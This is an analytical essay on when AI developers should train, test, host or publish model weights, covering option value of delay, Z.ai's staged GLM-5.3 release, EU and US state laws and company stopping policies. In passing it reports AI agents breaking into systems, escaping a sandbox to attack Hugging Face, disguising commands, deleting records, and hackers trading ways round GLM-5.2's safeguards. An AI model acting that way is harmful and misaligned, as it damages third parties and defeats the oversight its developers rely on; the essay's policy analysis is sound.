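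The calculation should also include benefits to defenders. The rise in expected harm from 101 to 108 could be the net result of attackers causing 10 more and defenders preventing 3 by using the same model to find and fix flaws. A developer that counted only the attackers would overstate the added harm. If defenders prevented 12 instead, publication would reduce expected harm by 2.

There is some evidence for such benefits. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for unknown software flaws, directly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They also warn that tools for finding flaws can help attackers, and that there is little evidence on how well measures to strengthen society's defences work against AI risks. In biology, they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. NTIA expected open weights to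 help cyber defenders, but noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. The benefit also depends on whether defenders can act on what a model finds. A hospital with no security staff may learn of a flaw but not fix it before an attacker uses it.

The developer has to use the same baseline for benefits as for harms. If a rival's model is already public, defenders have it too. In the example, attackers might then gain 1 from the second release and defenders 0.3, which leaves the same net addition of 0.7. A developer that claimed the full 3 for defenders but only 1 for attackers would wrongly conclude that its release made everyone safer, because it measured the benefit from before the rival's release and the harm from after it.

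## Decisions that cannot be undone

In a footnote to its 2025 post, METR says that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or giving the public access. If a company takes a model off its public API, outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and ending internal use removes the risks of that use. But if the company only stops training, the weights remain on its servers, and someone could steal them.

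If a developer stops work on a model but keeps the weights, they can still be stolen. Deleting every checkpoint and backup removes that risk, provided no copy exists elsewhere. This is hard to confirm, because an intruder may have gone unnoticed for years and a hosting partner may have an old backup.

METR was comparing training with access through an API. Publishing the weights is harder to reverse than either.

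| Decision | How the developer can reverse it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delete every copy of the weights | Stolen copies, and the knowledge of how to train the model again |
| Internal use | Stop the agents and withdraw staff access | Damage already done, such as the records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted |
| Hosted access | Switch off the service | Answers that customers saved, including attack code and material for distillation |
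| Publication | Take down the official download | Every copy that others hold, and every version they have made from it |

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. They recommend only a staged or restricted release for yellow-zone models, and say developers should suspend or postpone releasing a red-zone model until they have re-evaluated it. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they can only recommend that everyone else prepare for it.

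Copies also spread quickly. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One company may download a model many times, so the download count doesn't measure the number of holders. But if only 10,000 people had a copy, and each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of deleting it on request, the chance of every copy being deleted would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

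Weak safeguards also become permanent once a model's weights are published. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers trading ways to bypass the limits on GLM-5.2, including some they got from the model itself. The harm from a published model may still decrease as hospitals patch their software and criminals switch to better models.

### When to delete

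Deleting weights is also hard to reverse, since the developer would have to train the model again. The stored model in the earlier example has an expected loss from theft of $2 million a year. If retraining it would cost $8.4 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer will need it again, deletion has an expected cost of $840,000, less than half the expected loss it prevents in the first year. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected cost is $4.2 million, and deletion takes just over two years to pay for itself.

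A developer that deletes an old version must pay for any retraining, but if someone stole a version it had kept, much of the loss would fall on others, such as a hospital whose records the thief locked. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore keep too many old versions.

There are good reasons to keep some models. Anthropic could investigate the break-ins by Mythos 5 because it still had the model and could restart it partway through its transcripts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, which preserves the evidence and makes theft harder, though not impossible.

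### What waiting is worth

Keeping a choice open has value if new evidence could change it. Economists call this option value. A developer that waits a month can still publish the weights, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. Waiting has no option value if the developer will publish regardless of what it learns.

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being dangerous, and further testing has a chance *q* of revealing the danger if it exists. Release brings a benefit *B*, and a dangerous model also causes harm *H*. Waiting for the tests costs *D*. If the developer publishes now, the expected value is

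*B* − *pH*

If it waits, it avoids releasing a dangerous model with probability *pq*. Each time it does so, it prevents *H* but gives up *B*. Ignoring false alarms, waiting is better than publishing now when

*pq*(*H* − *B*) > *D*

In an invented example, *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.6, *B* = 100 and *H* = 2,000. Publishing now has an expected value of 100 − 0.02 × 2,000, or 60, so a developer that compared only the expected benefit and harm would publish. But the left side of the inequality is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,900, or 22.8, so the developer should wait if the loss from delay is smaller than that.

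Waiting is worth much less when the developer can withdraw access. Suppose it offers the model only through an API and continues testing while customers use it. If the tests reveal a danger, it switches the service off after a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm have occurred. Delaying the launch until testing ended would have prevented only that tenth, so the limit on *D* falls to 2.28. For the same model with the same risks, the developer can therefore justify a loss from delay ten times as large before publishing the weights as before a hosted launch.

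A developer can also combine the two by hosting the model during testing and publishing the weights afterwards. This has an expected value of 80.5, minus the value lost by delaying only the weights. Suppose delaying all access would lose 10, and hosted access cuts this loss to 5 because many users don't need the weights.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 60 |
| Keep the model private during testing, then publish | 72.8 |
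| Host the model during testing, then publish | 75.5 |

Hosting the model first is the best option here because it reduces the loss from delay by 5 and adds only 2.28 in expected net harm. If nearly everyone needed the weights rather than hosted access, and hosting therefore reduced that loss by less than 2.28, keeping the model completely private would be better.

### What breaks the calculation

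The inequality assumes that testing never wrongly identifies a safe model as dangerous. If this happens to 5 per cent of safe models and the developer then abandons them, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.98 × 0.05 × 100, or 4.9, and the limit on *D* falls from 22.8 to 17.9. If the false-alarm rate is above about 23 per cent, waiting isn't worthwhile even if *D* is zero. A false alarm does less damage if the developer can correct it with another month of testing.

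The limit also depends on what the developer does when tests show that a model is dangerous. If it would publish half of these models anyway, the limit halves to 11.4. A developer that can remove the danger before publishing also keeps the benefit of publication, which raises the limit to 24.

Nobody can measure *p* or *q* well, and the limit for publication is proportional to both. If the true *p* is 0.002, the limit is 2.28 instead of 22.8. *H* is just as uncertain, and a single figure for it leaves out the small chance of a much worse outcome.

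The calculation also treats testing as one block, whereas a developer has to decide how long to continue. Suppose each two-week period of testing reveals 40 per cent of the dangers still hidden. The first period is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,900, or 15.2. The second is worth 9.1 and the third 5.5, because fewer dangers remain to be found. If each period costs 6, the developer should stop after four weeks.

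Finally, the inequality includes only the value of what the developer learns. A delay can also give defenders time to fix software, which helps even if the tests miss the danger. If the delay cuts *H* by a tenth in those cases, it is worth another 0.02 × 0.4 × 200, or 1.6. Thieves also get more time to steal the weights, so a developer with poor security gains less from waiting.

### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

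Z.ai found an ability it hadn't planned for in GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. The company writes in *GLM-5.3* that as it scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

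On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. The stages that Tse and colleagues describe (vetted security partners, wider access, then published weights) followed one another quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and an API as ways to use the model before the weights were published. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days before the two weeks were due to end.

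Each stage could answer different questions.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own tests | How the model does on known tasks | Uses and attacks that its staff didn't think of |
| Vetted partners in controlled settings | What specialists can achieve, and which software needs fixing first | How malicious users would behave |
| Hosted access | What customers ask for, and which tricks get past the safeguards | What people could make by altering the weights |
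| Published weights | What outsiders build from the model, if they share it | Most private use, and anything in time to reverse the decision |

Hosted access is a weak test for rare misuse, especially over a few days, so seeing no attacks in a short trial is poor evidence that publishing the weights will be safe. If one customer in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack and 20,000 people use the service, the chance that they include even one such attacker is only 18 per cent. An attacker who knows that the weights are due in two weeks also has good reason to avoid a monitored service until then.

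Thinking Machines suggests adding hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further while its weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider could then see how customers change the model, and could still cut off their access. This allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but less than publishing the weights. It also suggests letting vetted researchers examine the model's internal workings. Tse and colleagues mention neither step for GLM-5.3.

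It's hard to tell how useful Z.ai's delay was. The company's page for the model gives benchmark scores but no safety evaluation results. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Tse and colleagues say the weights came out only after the evaluations were complete, but that could be true whether the decision to publish was a real one or a formality. If no result could have stopped publication, the delay had no option value, though it still gave defenders some time.

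Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Eleven days may be enough for a large software company to fix an urgent flaw, but a small hospital may not have installed the fix by then.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. A developer could at least write down, before testing starts, which results would make it postpone publication. Outsiders could then check whether postponement had been a real option.

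### Delay has costs

Some of the harm from delaying a release can't be undone either. Suppose a company would have used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on 15 August, but the weights aren't public yet, and a criminal exploits the flaw on 20 August. Publishing the weights on 25 August doesn't repair the damage. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages of a release have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

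The inequality already includes this loss as *D*, so it does not justify waiting indefinitely. Suppose all of a model's benefit comes during the three months before a better open model replaces it. A two-week delay then loses about 15 of the 100 units of benefit, which is below the limit of 22.8. A six-week delay loses 46 and would have to achieve far more to be justified. These figures probably overstate the loss, because people continue to use older models.

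Hosted access reduces the downside further, but not for defenders who need to run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after the July attack. Giving the weights early to a few such organisations would help, though each extra holder makes a leak more likely.

A developer may also count losses that society doesn't share. If a customer chooses Moonshot because Z.ai is late, Z.ai loses a sale, but the customer still has a model. Z.ai would bear only a small part of the harm if criminals used GLM-5.3 to attack hospitals. If it considered only its own gains and losses, Z.ai would therefore favour publishing earlier than if it considered everyone's.

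### Rivals may publish anyway

If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, waiting achieves much less. The limit on *D* falls to 2.28 if we apply the earlier assumption, that a rival's model removes nine-tenths of what a release adds, to both benefit and harm. Users would also lose less from the delay, because they could use the rival's model.

If a rival has an even chance of publishing immediately, the limit is halfway between 22.8 and 2.28, or about 12.5. That could still justify a two-week delay.

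The comparison with already open models also has to be based on the dangerous ability. Kimi K3, which was already open, was a poor reason to hurry the release of GLM-5.3. The two models tied on a general index of AI ability, but in Z.ai's own tests K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, 22 points less than GLM-5.3.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over open models may be exaggerated. It notes that K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in a joint British and American test, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it 20 times on average. This result is reassuring about K3 but is weak evidence about a model that did so much better on the same benchmark. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more alarmed and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat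 landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so the test results deserve more weight than his warning.

Testing can be useful even if a rival publishes first. If Z.ai had found in those eleven days that GLM-5.3 could break into a common type of hospital software, it could have warned the software's maker, whose customers would have been safer from every model with the same capability.

### Permanence is also a benefit

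Users may want open weights because nobody can take them back. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came out one day after the US government introduced new restrictions. The model's release statement, reproduced in *GLM-5.2 Is Out* (2026), objected to advanced AI becoming a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) calls this advantage "supply certainty", because no company or government can remotely switch off a downloaded copy.

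This benefits a hospital that builds its appointment system around a model. If, to use invented numbers, the hospital has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access to a hosted model, and switching would cost $2 million, certainty of access is worth about $100,000 a year. The hospital has to weigh this against the cost of running the model itself, which, as The Context notes, includes computing, operations and compliance. A long contract with a host would be cheaper, but it wouldn't protect the hospital from a government order.

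Users can keep an openly released model permanently, and a developer that leaves this benefit out of *B* will undervalue open release. But a delay only postpones the benefit. While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, a hospital worried about losing access could still download and keep GLM-5.2, so it only had to wait eleven days for the newer model. A criminal gang could also keep its copy permanently, and the purpose of the delay is to postpone the gang getting one.

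## What laws and company policies cover before release

Z.ai decided for itself to delay GLM-5.3, and in most places that decision still belongs to the developer. By late 2026 the EU and three US states had passed laws on the safety of the largest models. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, secure their weights and report what happens. None of them makes a developer get a government's approval before it trains a model or publishes its weights. (The rules on copyright, personal data and models built to make abuse images are separate and apply to models of any size.)

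### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies mainly once a company puts a model on the EU market, which can include offering the weights as a free download. Three provisions exclude most earlier work. Article 2(6) exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

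The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit these categories well. It damaged a real company, but the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a sandbox, so it could argue that the exemption for testing still applied.

One duty under the EU AI Act can begin before training starts. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. A developer that budgets 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows this at the planning stage, so the two weeks can begin then. The developer only has to inform the Commission and can carry on training. The duty applies to "providers",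 defined as those who put models on the market, so it may not cover a company that intends to keep its model to itself.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks (including those from development), report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts developers of smaller open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

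Some open-weight models don't qualify even for that. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence isn't open-source if some commercial users need a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro has such a condition, so the model probably doesn't qualify. It may also exceed the size limit of 10²⁵ operations. By the formula used earlier, a model with 104 billion active weights reaches that limit at about 16 trillion training tokens, which is a normal amount for a leading model. Kimi K2.5 stayed below the limit by Epoch AI's estimate, but the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it.

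The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It covers more of the development stage than the Act's exemptions might suggest. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it.

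They must also protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A developer that publishes a restricted model but holds back a stronger version must therefore keep protecting the stronger one. The Code waives this duty for any model less capable than one the public can already download. Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose other ways to show that it does.

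According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies someone else's published model becomes a provider itself when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. A criminal gang that removes the safeguards might also count as a provider, but it is unlikely to notify the Commission.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that considered how outsiders might alter it. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The shutdown requirement made an allowance for open weights by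 covering only copies under the developer's control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then set up a working group to draft a new approach, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This eventually led to SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

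New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

All three apply to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and none exempts open weights. But the threshold leaves out many open models. Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that amount by Epoch AI's estimate, and a model with as many active weights as K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Computation is a poor guide to danger, since Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2's hacking ability by fine-tuning it. In AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September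 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law generally does not cover people who fine-tune a published model, because a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used the required amount of computation itself or intends to.

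### What the state laws require at each stage

**Training.** From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This is closer to a company registration than a licence to train. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no information about the model's abilities. In Illinois, a developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

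Each law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from storing a model, which matches METR's point that just holding one can be dangerous. The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. (Illinois requires this only from 2028.) The laws don't set a minimum standard for that security, so a developer could comply by promising and delivering protection at RAND's second level, even if its model would attract spies who could defeat it.

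Developers must report theft of the weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copies a model in March and uses it in June to lock a hospital out of its records, the developer doesn't have to report the theft in March. It may have to report in June if a patient is hurt and the developer can connect the attack to the theft. New York's original version was stricter. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it required developers to report theft or escape of the weights when there was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Lawmakers replaced that definition with California's before the law took effect.

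The safety framework must also explain how a large developer reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles models that get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to disclose these assessments publicly.

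Most of the accidents in 2026 would have been hard to fit into the reporting rules. Claude's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. But the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI would have had to report this if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

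California gives a developer 15 days to report a qualifying incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe the incident happened. All three states require developers to report an imminent danger to life to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" includes giving third parties a model to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and a large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them. A large developer that finds a serious danger may still publish the weights, unless doing so would break its own framework.

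Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so vetted partners can test it before the report is due. Illinois also exempts sharing mainly for research. A developer that sent weights to 200 university groups, much as Meta did with LLaMA, could therefore say that it had not yet deployed the model. If one group leaked its copy, anyone could get the weights even though the developer had not published a report.

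The laws also restrict which baseline a developer can use. They exclude risk from information that is already publicly available, but only if it comes from somewhere other than an AI foundation model. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's open-weight model. This prevents developers from using earlier model releases to justify later ones, at least for risks from information.

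The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, starting in 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, not whether a particular model is safe to publish. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. For an open-weight model, this could be indefinitely, because people may keep using their copies.

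**Penalties.** New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

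State laws may also cover foreign developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California sets no explicit geographic limit. Since anyone in New York can download and run published weights, a large Chinese developer could fall within the law without an office there, though the state might struggle to collect a fine.

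### The US testing programme

The federal government has no comparable law, but it does test some models before release. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to set up a wider voluntary programme. The order requires no licence or permit (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

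The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a company can ask for that decision while still developing a model. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

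Officials showed the programme's framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed access logs and limit its own employees' use. These measures control possession and internal use, but they last only a month and depend on a planned release. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This avoids testing a weaker version than the one customers get, but the review then starts after most of the training and internal testing is over.

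The framework excludes open-weight models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, in response to reports that officials might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. His explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and he opposes the exclusion.

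The programme's definition could include Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 but would exclude the next version, 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish, even if the two were equally capable and the same firm tested both. MacCarthy writes that during a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 reached the internet through a mistake by the testing firm Irregular and altered another company's internal systems. When Meta disclosed this on 5 August, it was planning the release of 1.2 and had opened 1.1 to the public through an API almost four weeks earlier.

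It isn't clear how the definition treats a model like K3.1 Pro, whose developer hosted it first and published the weights later. If the definition depends on the developer's stated plan, a company could avoid review by promising to publish the weights, although it could also decline to take part.

The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still described open models as excluded, and officials had not yet settled which agencies would do what. CAISI can test open models once their weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights.

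### Official guidance in the US and China

The US standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance that applies earlier than the testing programme. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (draft AI 800-1) advises developers to anticipate at the planning stage how people could misuse a model. If a developer is relying on secrecy to prevent misuse, the draft recommends controlling the risk of theft before developing the model. The second version, from January 2025, gives more attention than the first to open models and marginal risk.

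TC260, a national standards committee in China, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also guidance rather than law. Tse and colleagues cite version 3.0, issued on 14 September 2026, for its advice on open models, though their text calls it version 2.0. By their account, TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities. These steps apply at publication or afterwards, and they depend on the cooperation of people the developer can't supervise. Tse and colleagues mention no point at which a developer should stop training under the Chinese framework.

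### When companies say they will stop

Several companies have promised more than these laws require. METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found that eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. Amazon, xAI and Naver covered only deployment. The twelve did not include most of the leading open-weight developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

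OpenAI's policy distinguishes between two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs suitable security during development and strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create a new kind of severe threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Of all these policies, this requirement most clearly addresses METR's warning about unreleased models, but it depends on OpenAI recognising in time that a model has reached the Critical level. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came partly from a research model with no planned release. The safeguards required for High models are harder to provide with open weights.

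Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development in February 2026, when it replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that METR compared. That version set out safeguards for each level of ability and conditions for pausing. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The commitment is therefore weakest when several companies are close together and each is under the most pressure to hurry.

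Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. METR counts Google DeepMind's policy among the eight that set conditions for halting development. In September 2025, the company said it would review the safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical capability levels for automating AI research. This review covers one of the riskiest kinds of internal use, but not an ordinary cybersecurity test.

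Under Meta's policy, as quoted by METR, the company will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already published a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta could conclude that its own model did not reach the threshold. The policy would therefore permit a comparison with rivals' models that the state laws' baseline partly rules out.

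State law gives these promises some force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the developer can legally change the framework, including by weakening its stopping rule. California and New York require only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Illinois will require the same from 2028.

### Green, yellow and red zones

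Tse and colleagues propose three zones designed from the start for open-weight models. A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the published version and for versions outsiders might make, including ones with the safeguards removed. The developer can then publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring after release.

A yellow-zone model's risks are tolerable only if further measures are in place. For closed models, these include identity checks on users. A developer can't enforce such checks on published weights, so the framework allows only a staged or restricted release for yellow open-weight models. It allows full publication only for green models. A developer that moves from a restricted stage to a public download is therefore in effect claiming that the model has become green, though Tse and colleagues don't spell this out. For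 GLM-5.3, Z.ai would have had to reach that conclusion within eleven days of announcing the delay.

A model enters the red zone when it crosses a red line. The red lines come from a companion framework for AI models in general and cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. The framework's general definition of the red zone includes restrictions on both development and deployment, but its instructions for open-weight models call only for suspending or postponing release. A developer that followed those instructions alone could keep training and using a red-zone model internally.

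The framework is voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in. Tse and colleagues give no numerical boundaries, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. But Z.ai helped write the framework, so outsiders can at least judge its next release against it.

### Three cases under the main rules

The table is for a model large enough to be covered by every law, from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Ordinary laws on hacking, negligence and theft also apply in each case. New York's rules take effect in 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties in 2028.

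| Rule | An unreleased model is stolen | A test damages a third party | A dangerous model is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not covered if the model was never due to reach the market | Unclear, because most testing before marketing is exempt | The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk; the Commission can seek a recall, but copies remain |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Report the theft within five days | Report serious harm to people, property or essential services | Do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
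| California's SB 53 | Report within 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | The same, or if the harm is catastrophic or the model's deception shows a greater catastrophic risk | Publish a risk summary by the day of release; no ban |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | As in California, but within 72 hours | As in California, but within 72 hours | As in California; Illinois adds a yearly audit of the developer |
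| US testing programme | Secure storage during the review, for closed models only | No known duty to report | Open-weight models excluded |
| OpenAI's policy | Security required from the High level upwards | Safeguards during development required at the Critical level | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Zones concern release, not theft | Zones concern release, not testing accidents | Postpone if red; after publication, help others prepare |

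## Where controls on open models should begin

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public dispute about what governments should require and when.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's response

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came unexpectedly close to the leading American ones. Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Google and OpenAI soon signed too. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

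The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. Free models create demand for the chips, hosting or software that many signatories sell, so the number of signatures is better evidence of commercial support than of safety.

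Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In Anthropic's response, published on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever advocating a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals.

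Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether a model is published, because the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's army and security services. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. To deal with misuse and misbehaving models, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

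He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls Amodei's statement ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models that fail can't be released, mandatory testing could keep the strongest open models off the market without a formal ban. That would also suit a company that sells closed models.

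Four proposals cover most of the positions in this dispute. Many supporters would combine them, but the table shows what each would do on its own about the four kinds of harm defined earlier.

| Proposal | Harm done by training | Harm before release | Theft of stored weights | Misuse of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control harmful use | Not covered | Holds the developer responsible for its own use | Punishes thieves but doesn't guard the weights | Protects likely victims; can't stop private use |
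| Permit release by default | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Blocks only models with strong evidence of catastrophic danger |
| Require proof of safety before publication | Not covered | Not covered, and testing can itself cause harm | Not covered, and longer testing gives thieves more time | Acts at the developer's last chance to prevent it |
| Set conditions before or during training | Can limit data and methods | Can require containment and monitoring | Can require security first | Helps if the conditions limit what the model learns |

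### Control harmful use

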